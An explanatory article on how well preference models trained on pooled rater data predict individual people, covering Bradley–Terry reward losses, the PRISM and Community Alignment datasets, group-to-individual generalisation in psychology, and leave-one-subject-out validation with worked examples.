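# How well preference models trained on pooled data predict individual people, and how leave-one-subject-out validation tests it

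## Preference models, pooled data and the individual

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options a person will choose, such as two summaries of an article, two product designs or two chatbot answers. AI developers train these models on large collections of human choices. They usually pool the data, training one model on everyone's choices with no record of who made them, and then judge the model by how often it is right on average. A model with a good average may predict some people very well and others no better than chance. The average also doesn't show how well the model will predict someone who contributed no data. Leave-one-subject-out validation tests this by training the model on everyone but one person, testing it on that person and repeating the process for each person.

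### From choices to scores

The basic unit of data is the pairwise comparison. A rater (a person whose choices or scores are in the dataset) reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. The usual way to get from such picks to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a score r and assumes that

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

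The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a score of 1.5 and B has a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that A wins is σ(1), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

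Chatbots constantly produce new text, so a fixed list of scores is of little use. Developers need a function that gives any prompt and response a numerical score. They usually build one by adding a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single score. A preference model whose score is used to train an AI system is called a reward model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes two steps. Developers first fit the reward model to human comparisons. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model replaces the raters in the second step, its errors about people enter the chatbot's training. Some developers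 instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the question of whose preferences count remains, because DPO keeps the same score difference in implicit form.

### A loss function with no person in it

To fit a reward model, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to what the rater picked. For one comparison the standard loss is

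L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training changes the model's parameters until the average loss over the whole dataset is as low as it will go.

The loss depends on a prompt and two responses, with no variable for the rater. Suppose four people compare the same two responses, and three pick A while one picks B. The average loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.75, which means a score difference of about 1.1. The fitted model then gives each of them a 75 per cent chance of picking A, including the person who picked B. The fitted difference would be the same if all four wavered and each picked A three times out of four, so the scores can't distinguish people who disagree with each other from people who each waver.

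Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) state the assumption formally in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. The pooled model treats the probability that one response beats another as the average of that probability over all users, which they liken to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences. Removing the assumption takes little extra data, since each comparison needs only a label, which can be anonymous, for the rater who made it. The model can then estimate the probability that a particular person prefers one response to the other, which makes it a personalised model.

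According to the economics survey, the pooled score also reflects an aggregation rule, which comes from how the developers sampled comparisons, how they modelled the labels and which loss they used, so it isn't a neutral measure of what "people" want. Sampling matters because, in the standard loss, a rater who supplies ten times as many comparisons as another has ten times the weight.

Pooling can still be appropriate. Barreto and colleagues show that when all users share the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between them is no more accurate than a pooled model and may need more training data to match it. How much accuracy a pooled model loses by ignoring who the user is depends on how much people's preferences differ, which has to be measured from data.

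### One average, many populations

Preference models are usually evaluated by held-out pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in training in which the model scores the response the person picked higher than the other. Random guessing gives about 50 per cent. The size of the score difference does not affect accuracy.

The same overall accuracy can come from very different results for individuals. If a pooled model is tested on 100 held-out comparisons from each of ten people and gets 700 of the 1,000 right, it may be right 70 per cent of the time for each person. It could equally be right 80 per cent of the time for eight of them and 30 per cent for the other two. Reversing the model's predictions for those two would give 70 per cent accuracy, so their choices are predictable but run against the pattern the model learned.

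Three quantities describe what the average leaves out, and discussions of whether a model "generalises to individuals" often run them together.

The *unseen-person gap* is the model's accuracy on new choices by people in the training data, minus its accuracy on choices by people who are not in it. A large gap means the model has learned patterns that hold for its own raters but not for others. Barreto and colleagues similarly distinguish intra-user generalisation, to new prompts and responses for known raters, from inter-user generalisation, to anyone in the population.

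The *between-person spread* is how much the model's accuracy varies from person to person. One measure of it is the standard deviation of the individual accuracies. When the spread is large, the average accuracy is a poor predictor of the model's accuracy for any given person.

The *personalisation gain* is the accuracy of a model fitted to a person minus the accuracy of the pooled model on the same choices. A large gain means the person's own choices contain usable information about their taste that the pooled model misses.

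Any of these can be large while another is zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. If this example is extended to two camps of equal size, a pooled model gives the two styles nearly equal scores and is right about half the time for everyone, in the training data or not. The unseen-person gap and the spread are both zero. A model fitted to each person might be right 90 per cent of the time, a gain of 40 points.

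Suppose instead that half the population shares a common taste and the other half picks almost at random. The pooled model is right 90 per cent of the time for the first half and 50 per cent for the second. Accuracy varies widely between people, but it is the same overall for new people as for those in the training data, because both groups contain the same mixture. A personalised model would not do better on the second half, because there is nothing to learn from random picks.

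The gap can also be large when personalisation brings no gain. This could happen if raters write their own prompts and only one of them, who likes short answers, asks about marathon training. A flexible pooled model can learn that questions about marathons go with short answers. It will then predict this rater's next choices well without a label for the person, because the topic identifies the rater, so a personalised model adds nothing. The pooled model will be wrong about a new person who asks about marathons and wants a long answer.

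Two of the quantities can both be near zero in real data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on English-language choices from the Community Alignment dataset, a shared model did about as well on unseen people as on those it was fitted to, and adding terms for individual users made no measurable difference. These results don't determine the between-person spread.

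Averaging over comparisons may also produce a different figure from weighting each person equally, even when the predictions are the same. Lee and colleagues average over comparisons and report seen and unseen users separately. This kind of average gives more weight to people who rated more comparisons. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249, so an average over all comparisons can give one person nearly ten times the weight of a typical one.

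### PRISM and Community Alignment

Research on individual preferences between chatbot answers relies heavily on two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Both label every choice with its rater. HH, an older dataset with 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, doesn't separate them by person, so nobody can compute any of the three quantities from it.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people through the crowdwork platform Prolific in late 2023. The 75 countries usually cited for the dataset are participants' countries of birth. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the UK and US samples had 300 people each, matched to census quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample as a whole still skews White, Western and educated.

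Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and values, and wrote a short "constitution" for how an AI should behave. Participants were then asked to hold six conversations with language models, two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. In each conversation, they wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, and at every later turn the participant rated two new responses from that model. The responses in these later pairs are more alike than the opening responses and get closer scores.

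PRISM participants scored responses, and researchers derive choices from those scores by treating the higher-scored response as preferred. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds noise to one person's ratings and makes scores hard to compare across people. Converting scores into pairs solves the second problem, because each pair compares two scores from the same person, but it doesn't remove the noise.

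Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built Community Alignment with 3,603 annotators in five countries, hired through a data-labelling company. The paper also includes a separate survey of 15,000 people by the polling firm YouGov, and Eldagla and colleagues mix up the two numbers when they describe Community Alignment as a 15,000-participant study. The annotators saw four responses at a time and picked the one they preferred, over two to four turns. They were told to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Some opening prompts came from a fixed list, and the annotators wrote the rest and every follow-up.

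| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Origin of raters | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons in total | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Rater's task | Score each response on a slider | Pick one response of four |
| Source of responses | 21 language models | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
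| Share of comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

In these counts, which come from Zhang and colleagues, a "comparison" is one turn with all its responses. Picking one response out of four gives three training pairs, the winner against each loser, while giving all four different slider scores gives six. Studies that count pairs therefore report larger numbers per person than the table does.

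The datasets also differ in how their responses were generated, which affects what can be learned from them about individuals. If all four candidate responses express much the same outlook, a rater with a different outlook has no way to show it. Zhang and colleagues found that when they drew four responses independently from one model, in 60 to 80 per cent of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed what the World Values Survey calls survival values, an emphasis on economic and physical security. For Community Alignment, they instead asked the model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values, a technique they call negatively correlated sampling. On the first turn, annotators saw three such responses and one ordinary one.

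They tested the difference on PRISM's own prompts. GPT-4o labelled which response better fitted a given value, and they used DPO to train a small Llama model on those labels. When trained on PRISM's original responses, the model beat the untrained one in 53 to 63 per cent of judgements, depending on the value. When trained on negatively correlated responses, it won 70 to 96 per cent. Because the labels came from a machine and the experiment covers only two dimensions of values, PRISM may still contain plenty of information about individual taste in tone or length. But the result suggests that a failure to find individual differences in PRISM could be partly due to the responses people had to choose from.

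PRISM's other weakness for this purpose is that almost every prompt has only one rater. When a model does worse on one participant than on another, the participants may differ in taste, or one may have asked harder questions. Kirk and colleagues could get around this only by searching for clusters of near-identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked whether God exists. They report that people's ratings still differed within such clusters. Community Alignment allows the same check on a much larger scale, with 2,582 prompts each answered by at least ten people.

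## What is lost by averaging over people

Barreto and colleagues describe a simple game in which it is easy to calculate how much accuracy a pooled model loses by making the same prediction for everyone.

### A two-option game

A player chooses between two responses, A and B, on behalf of someone drawn at random from a population. Each person has some probability z of preferring A. The player scores a point if the person prefers the same response, so the expected score is the accuracy of a model that predicts the person's choice.

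If the player has to choose before learning who the person is, the best strategy is to go with the population average, written E[z]. The player always chooses A if the average is at least 0.5 and always chooses B otherwise, which earns

max(E[z], 1 − E[z]).

If the player learns who the person is first, and knows that person's z, the best strategy is to choose whatever the person usually prefers. This earns

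E[max(z, 1 − z)],

which is never lower.

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A with probability 0.9 and the other 40 per cent prefer it with probability 0.1. The average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so an uninformed player, who knows only the average, always chooses A and is right 58 per cent of the time. An informed player, who knows each person's probability, chooses A for the majority and B for the minority and is right 90 per cent of the time. Both players choose A for the majority, so the whole difference comes from the minority, for whom the uninformed player is right only 10 per cent of the time. The informed player is still wrong 10 per cent of the time because people do not always repeat their own choices.

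Choosing answers at random, in proportion to their popularity, still gives people answers they don't prefer. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49 per cent of people every time, while choosing at random disappoints everyone about half the time.

Pooling lowers accuracy only if people fall on different sides of 0.5. Suppose half the population always prefers A (z = 1) and the other half is indifferent (z = 0.5). The informed and uninformed players both score 0.75, because B isn't a better prediction for anyone. If instead half the population has z = 0.6 and the other half has z = 0.4, the informed player scores 0.6 and the uninformed player scores 0.5. The variance of z across people, which Barreto and colleagues say pooling ignores, is a poor measure of this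 loss. The variance is 0.0625 in the first population, where pooling doesn't lower accuracy, and 0.01 in the second, where pooling lowers it by ten percentage points.

The difference between the two players' scores is the most that personalisation could gain on that pair, because the informed player knows z exactly, while a real model has to estimate it from a few of the person's choices.

### One score per response

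A trained pooled model can do worse than the uninformed player, because the player can side with the majority on every pair, while a reward model must derive all its predictions from a single score for each response.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when choices depend on something the model can't see, which they call hidden context, training with the standard loss ranks responses by their Borda count. The Borda count, a quantity from voting theory, is the average probability that a response beats the other responses, taken over everyone in the population. The rater's identity is hidden context if the data carry no rater labels, and so are the rater's instructions if the developers merge data from two different tasks. The proof covers an idealised case with unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite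 set of responses, and a model that can give each response any score.

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C, while 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses consistently. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 0.6. B loses to A by the same margin, but everyone prefers it to C, so its average win rate is (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7. A pooled Bradley–Terry model fitted to these percentages therefore gives B the highest score and a 58 per cent chance of beating A, although only 40 per cent of people prefer B to A.

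| Pair | Single-score model | Majority choice on each pair | Model that knows the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| A or C | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| B or C | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 73% | 100% |

Voting theorists have long known of this problem. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning methods for collective decisions, standard RLHF objectives share it with the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. In the example, the majority could put A on top by falsely reporting that they prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a model have the same incentive to misreport.

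The Borda count also does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of customers find the mention a slight nuisance, worth −1, and the other 20 per cent value it at +10. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so customers as a whole gain from it. But answers with the mention win only 20 per cent of comparisons, so the pooled model learns to score them lower.

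More data of the same kind would not correct this. If the low-income students valued the mention at +2, the average would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be better overall, yet every customer would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Rater labels would let a model predict that a particular student wants the information, but not how much that student gains from it compared with how much the others lose.

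The ranking learned from pooled data generally matches the ranking by average value if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Giving less weight to strong feelings is also not always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

In a small simulation, the learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average value, as the theory predicts. The theory fits real reward models less well, because developers don't draw pairs uniformly at random and a neural network can't score each response independently when the same parameters produce all the scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an argument by Dai and Fleisig that voting theory deals with a fixed list of candidates, whereas chatbot responses come from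 a vast, structured space and the model changes as developers collect more data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context without rater labels. Their method fits a distribution of scores to each response, for example by estimating a mean and a standard deviation. A wide distribution suggests that choices about that response depend on something missing from the data. Like an ordinary pooled score, the method can't separate disagreement between people from one rater's inconsistency, both of which count as hidden context.

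### Group patterns and individual people

Psychologists debated averaging over people well before reward models existed. In a 2004 manifesto, Peter Molenaar objected that most psychological research measures many people once or a few times and then draws conclusions about how individuals work. MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, a page on a Utrecht University methods site, quotes him: "What is lacking is the scientific study of the individual".

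Molenaar based his argument on the mathematical concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if statistics computed across many people at one moment match statistics computed for one person over time. This requires that the same process operate in everyone and that its mean and variance stay constant. Molenaar and Campbell (2009), in *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology*, conclude that results from comparing people with each other apply to an individual only in the rare cases that meet these conditions.

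For example, faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they are more experienced, but a given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Someone who applied the group-level correlation to an individual would get the direction of the effect wrong.

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured how much correlations within individuals differ from correlations across people in six existing datasets from the United States and the Netherlands. Five contained repeated reports of mood or symptoms, and one contained heart recordings. In the first dataset, 78 people answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. For each pair of measures, Fisher and colleagues computed one correlation per person, across that person's observations over time, and one per occasion, across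 all the people measured on that occasion. The table gives the average of each set of correlations, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Pair of measures | Within one person over time | Across people on one occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
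| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| Positive and negative mood, people with personality disorders | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| Positive and negative mood, people with depression | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| Positive and negative mood, mindfulness trial | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Positive and negative mood, low arousal, Dutch diary study | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
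| Positive and negative mood, high arousal, Dutch diary study | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

Fisher and colleagues judged that the averages agreed for four of the nine pairs and disagreed for five, including the heart-rate pair, where the disagreement appeared only after they removed the influence of each measurement on the next. For every pair, the correlations varied much more from person to person than from occasion to occasion. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that the correlation between fear and avoidance was always positive across people, but some individuals showed no correlation and a few showed a negative one.

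The study's best-known figure, from its abstract, is that variance is two to four times larger within individuals than within groups, but these are ratios of standard deviations. The comparison is also uneven. The group figures come from measuring the same people repeatedly, so they vary mainly through sampling error. Even if the true value never changes, a correlation of 0.46 among 78 people has a sampling error of about 0.09, close to the 0.11 that Fisher and colleagues observed. A larger sample of people would therefore have produced a larger ratio, even if the individuals differed no more from one another.

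With about 130 observations per person, sampling error alone would spread the individual correlations between fear and avoidance by roughly 0.08. The observed spread was 0.23, or 0.21 after correcting for carry-over between measurements, so most of the variation reflects real differences between people.

Adolf and Fried (2019), in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, accept these data but think the conclusion is too strong. Ergodicity guarantees that group results apply to individuals, but weaker conditions can be enough. Group and individual results may agree once researchers control for how people differ or change over time, which Adolf and Fried call conditional equivalence. They therefore treat ergodicity as a matter of degree. How much researchers must control for depends on the phenomenon, the population and the time span. Even a randomised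 trial supports conclusions only about the average person, and only if effects are stable over time. In a later response to Molenaar, *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, Borsboom and Haslbeck agree that results rarely transfer between the two levels, although researchers often use similar statistical models at both.

A personalised preference model is an attempt at this kind of control, since its predictions depend on who is choosing. The psychological evidence supports this approach only by analogy, because none of the six datasets contains choices between options and several samples consisted of people recruited for their psychiatric diagnoses.

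The typing correlation reverses because people differ in overall skill. Pairwise data avoid this part of the problem because one person makes each comparison. If all raters see similar prompts, the effect of length that a pooled model learns is roughly an average of the effects within people. But that average can be wrong for many of them. If longer answers win 60 per cent of the time overall, a large minority of raters may consistently prefer shorter ones.

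### Learning about new people from a sample

Developers train on data from a limited number of raters, and most of a chatbot's eventual users are not among them. Barreto and colleagues define intra-user generalisation as a low expected loss on new comparisons by those raters, and inter-user generalisation as a low expected loss for a person drawn at random from the whole population.

When the population is much larger than the set of raters, almost everyone drawn from it is new to the model. A personalised model has no information about a new person's taste, so it needs a few of that person's choices as calibration data. Barreto and colleagues treat calibration as part of the model, which fits the person's own parameters to these choices before making predictions.

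They also derive a limit on how far a model's loss on its raters can be from its loss on the population. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population, make n comparisons each. Let L_S be a model's average loss on these comparisons and L_D its expected loss on the whole population, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any one model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

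|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the within-person variance, which measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. B is the between-person variance, which measures how much people's average losses differ from each other. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, a B of 0.01 means that individual accuracies have a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

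Averaging each rater's n losses gives one number per rater. More comparisons from the same rater make that number more precise, so n divides W, but they provide no information about people outside the sample, so n does not divide B. Adding raters reduces the effect of both variances.

With δ = 0.05, W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound |
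|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.044 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

Doubling the comparisons from each of 100 raters barely changes the bound, and even unlimited comparisons from them leave it at 0.042. Doubling the number of raters takes the same 2,000 comparisons and reduces the bound to 0.030. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest with one comparison per rater.

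Collecting one comparison per rater works well for estimating a population average but is much less useful for personalisation. Researchers can learn little about someone's taste from a single choice, and they need several of a person's choices to measure a model's accuracy for that person. Barreto and colleagues present the result as a guide to the trade-off, since recruiting many raters for a few comparisons each may not be feasible.

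The error can be well below the bound. With 100 raters and 10 comparisons each, the standard error of the average loss is √(0.014 / 100), or about 0.012, which is a quarter of the bound. The result also assumes that developers draw raters at random from the people who will use the model. If they recruit only crowdworkers, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise for crowdworkers but may not improve it for anyone else.

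A trained model needs a further allowance because training selects it for low loss on these particular raters. Barreto and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which limits how much worse the trained model can be than the best model of the same type. The formula is similar, but g becomes ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models needed to approximate every model of that type to within a small tolerance. More flexible types have a larger N, but g grows slowly with N. With δ = 0.05, raising N from one to a million increases g from 3.7 to 17.5.

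This second result shows when it is worth giving a model the chooser's identity. This information makes the model more flexible, which increases N. If people disagree, it can also greatly lower the best achievable loss, as in the two-option game. It may reduce the between-person variance, because a model that adapts to everyone can be about equally accurate for everyone. In their experiments with simulated raters, the personalised model's advantage grew with the number of raters and the diversity of their preferences.

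If everyone has the same preferences, modeling each person separately takes more data and predicts no better. In the game, both players score 0.9 when every person has z = 0.9.

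## How leave-one-subject-out validation works

Barreto and colleagues' bound doesn't show how accurate a particular model is for new people. To measure that, researchers need to test the model on people whose choices it has never seen. Leave-one-subject-out validation (LOSO) does this with an existing dataset. Researchers leave out one rater, train the model on the others, and test it on the rater they left out, repeating this for every rater.

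### The procedure

LOSO is a form of cross-validation, which repeatedly splits a dataset into a part for training and a part for testing. Each test part is called a fold, and in LOSO every fold is one person. With m raters, the steps are:

1. Set aside all of one rater's comparisons.
2. Work out any normalisation from the other m − 1 raters alone. If the model uses response length in standard deviations from the mean, for example, compute that mean and standard deviation without the absent rater.
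3. Choose settings such as the learning rate, again from the m − 1 raters alone. This takes an inner round of validation, in which some of those raters serve as test cases for the settings.
4. Train the model on the m − 1 raters with the chosen settings.
5. Predict the absent rater's comparisons and record the share the model gets right.
6. Discard the model, put the rater back and repeat with the next one, until every rater has had a turn.

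*Cross-Validation Approaches for Replicability in Psychology* (Koul, Becchio and Cavallo, 2018) recommends leave-one-subject-out validation and related methods to psychologists as a "simulated replication" when repeating a study is not feasible.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to get wrong. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, warn that researchers very often choose the settings that minimise error over the whole dataset. Data from the test subjects then influences the choice of model, so its accuracy on them overstates how well it would predict new people. Normalisation can leak information in a similar way. If the model has to work from someone's first choice, scaling each person's data by their own mean is a mistake, because a new person doesn't have a mean yet.

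### A worked example with ten raters

LOSO produces one accuracy per person. Suppose it gives these results for ten raters, one of whom supplied far more comparisons than the others:

| Rater | Comparisons | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| B | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| C | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| D | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| E | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| F | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| G | 20 | 13 | 65% |
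| H | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| I | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| J | 20 | 7 | 35% |

The mean over people is the average of the last column, 66 per cent. The between-person spread is a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points. The worst tenth is the average accuracy for the tenth of people the model predicts least well. With ten raters, that is only J, at 35 per cent; with 1,000 raters, it would be the average of the lowest 100. Two of the ten raters, I and J, are below 50 per cent, so the share below chance is 20 per cent. Some of the spread is sampling noise, because 20 comparisons per person give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy for that person.

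The mean over comparisons is 75 per cent (285 correct predictions out of 380). It is nine points higher than the mean over people because rater A supplied more than half the data and is also the easiest to predict. If A had made only 20 comparisons, and the model had predicted them with the same accuracy, both means would be 66 per cent.

The 66 per cent figure estimates how well the model predicts a person drawn at random, while the 75 per cent figure estimates how well it predicts a comparison drawn at random from this dataset. The second figure might be more useful for a service with a few heavy users, but only if those users resemble the heavy contributors to the dataset.

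### Record-wise validation

Record-wise validation splits individual observations at random, so most people have data in both the training and test sets. Saeb and colleagues illustrate the danger with four imaginary people and a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. A model trained on three of them and tested on the fourth misdiagnoses the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so it is right about half the time.

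Now suppose there are ten recordings of each person and the researchers split the recordings at random. The training data include recordings of a healthy person who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second, so the model classifies that person's other recordings correctly, and everyone else's too. Its accuracy is 100 per cent, although it has only learned to recognise four people.

Saeb and colleagues then compared the two methods on real data. Thirty people had carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and climbing and descending stairs. The dataset contained 10,299 records, each with 561 measurements from 2.56 seconds of movement. Saeb and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to identify the activity in each record. They varied the number of people and the number of folds, and repeated each test 100 times.

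Splitting the data by person gave an error rate of 27 per cent with two people and two folds, where the model trains on one person and is tested on the other. The error fell to 9 per cent with 30 people, and to about 7 per cent with 30 folds, one for each person, which is LOSO. Splitting by record gave an error of about 2 per cent, which hardly changed with more people or folds.

This experiment is closer to preference data than the Parkinson's example, in which recognising a patient gives away the diagnosis. The record-wise model did better here because it had already seen how the phone's owner sits and walks, although recognising the owner doesn't reveal which they are doing. Similarly, a rater's other choices show what they tend to like, although knowing who the rater is doesn't reveal which response they will pick.

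To find out which method was closer to the truth, Saeb and colleagues simulated people whose true error rate they could measure. Half of the people in each dataset were ill. Each person had 100 records with ten features, and the value of a feature was

y = aβ + bu + cv + dε,

where β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a random offset that stays the same across all of one person's records, v is fresh noise in every record, and ε is a small component common to everyone. They held a and d fixed, varied b and c between 0 and 2, and reported results for 4, 12 and 32 people. They then tested every trained model on ten further simulated people.

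With four people, larger personal offsets greatly raised the subject-wise error, where the data were split by person. They did not raise the record-wise error, because the training data reflected nearly everyone's offset. With 32 people, larger offsets raised both errors, but the record-wise error stayed lower. The error on the ten new people was close to the subject-wise estimate and far above the record-wise one.

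The two estimates grew closer as the number of people increased, because it became harder for the model to tell people apart by their features. This may partly explain why Eldagla and colleagues found almost no unseen-person gap for a shared model in Community Alignment, which has thousands of raters. A personalised model that receives rater labels doesn't need to infer who is choosing, so more raters would not close the gap in the same way.

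Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had split their data by record. Among the 47 papers that reported a usable accuracy, the median error was 5.6 per cent for those that split by record and 13 per cent for those that split by subject. The papers covered different problems, so this difference is weaker evidence than the experiment, in which only the split changed.

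### An objection to splitting by person

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents two reviewers' views of Saeb et al. and a reply. In it, Max Little argues that splitting by person does not fix the underlying problem and can create a new one.

Little's argument starts from data in which each person's records cluster around different values but are otherwise independent of each other. In speech recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, for example, one feature had a different distribution for each person, yet one recording from a person was almost uncorrelated with the next. If such records are independent draws from a mixture of people, a random split gives training and test data with the same distribution, as cross-validation requires. Removing a whole person makes the two distributions differ.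 The model may then fail on that person because the training data lack part of the pattern, and Little suggests this as another explanation for the higher subject-wise errors.

Saeb and colleagues reply that a diagnostic model has to work on patients it has never seen, so it should be tested on such patients. They say that with record-wise validation and a small group of people, a model could appear to diagnose a disease from the length of a patient's nose. They think the record-wise estimate will probably be too optimistic whenever the data contain anything specific to a person.

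On this point, their argument is stronger for new people. Little shows that LOSO poorly estimates accuracy on further records from the same people. But a new person will also differ from everyone in the training data, so the mismatch he describes will also occur when the model is used. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, says that testing predictions for new people requires the error averaged over people, so all of a person's data must be in either the training set or the test set. If the model will be used on someone whose past is known, the relevant error is the one for that particular person, whose data should be in both sets.

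Little's argument about confounding is stronger. Confounding occurs when a model relies on something that happens to accompany the outcome. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can pass a subject-wise test by detecting age, and researchers may trust the result because they used the recommended method. Similarly, if all the raters in a preference dataset are crowdworkers who skim long answers, a model may predict each new crowdworker well and still be wrong about people who read to the end. The reply assumes that researchers recruit people at random from the target population, but they rarely do so for preference datasets.

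Varoquaux agrees that changing the validation method can measure a confound but not remove it. In work on brain images, he and his colleagues left out whole imaging sites to see whether a diagnosis carried over to a new site. A similar test on Community Alignment would leave out all the raters from one country.

Little advises running both kinds of validation and investigating any difference. For preference models, the difference estimates the unseen-person gap, provided both tests train on similar amounts of data. Saeb and colleagues concede that LOSO can still overestimate performance, because developers who have looked at all the data may adjust the model to suit it. They recommend keeping test people's data separate from the start or running a preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to their method before collecting new data.

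### Choosing what to hold out

The right split for a preference model depends on how much the developers will know about its users.

| Intended use | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| New choices by known people | Some conversations from every person | The same people's other conversations |
| New people with no data | All conversations from some people | All conversations from everyone else |
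| New people after calibration | All conversations from some people, plus a few choices from each new person | The new people's other conversations |

For people already in the training data, holding out whole conversations is safer than holding out single comparisons. Turns in the same conversation share a topic and often a style, so a random split would test the model on text much like its training data. If tastes may change, the test conversations should also be the most recent ones. Saeb and colleagues point out that randomly splitting one patient's history lets a model use later data to predict earlier data.

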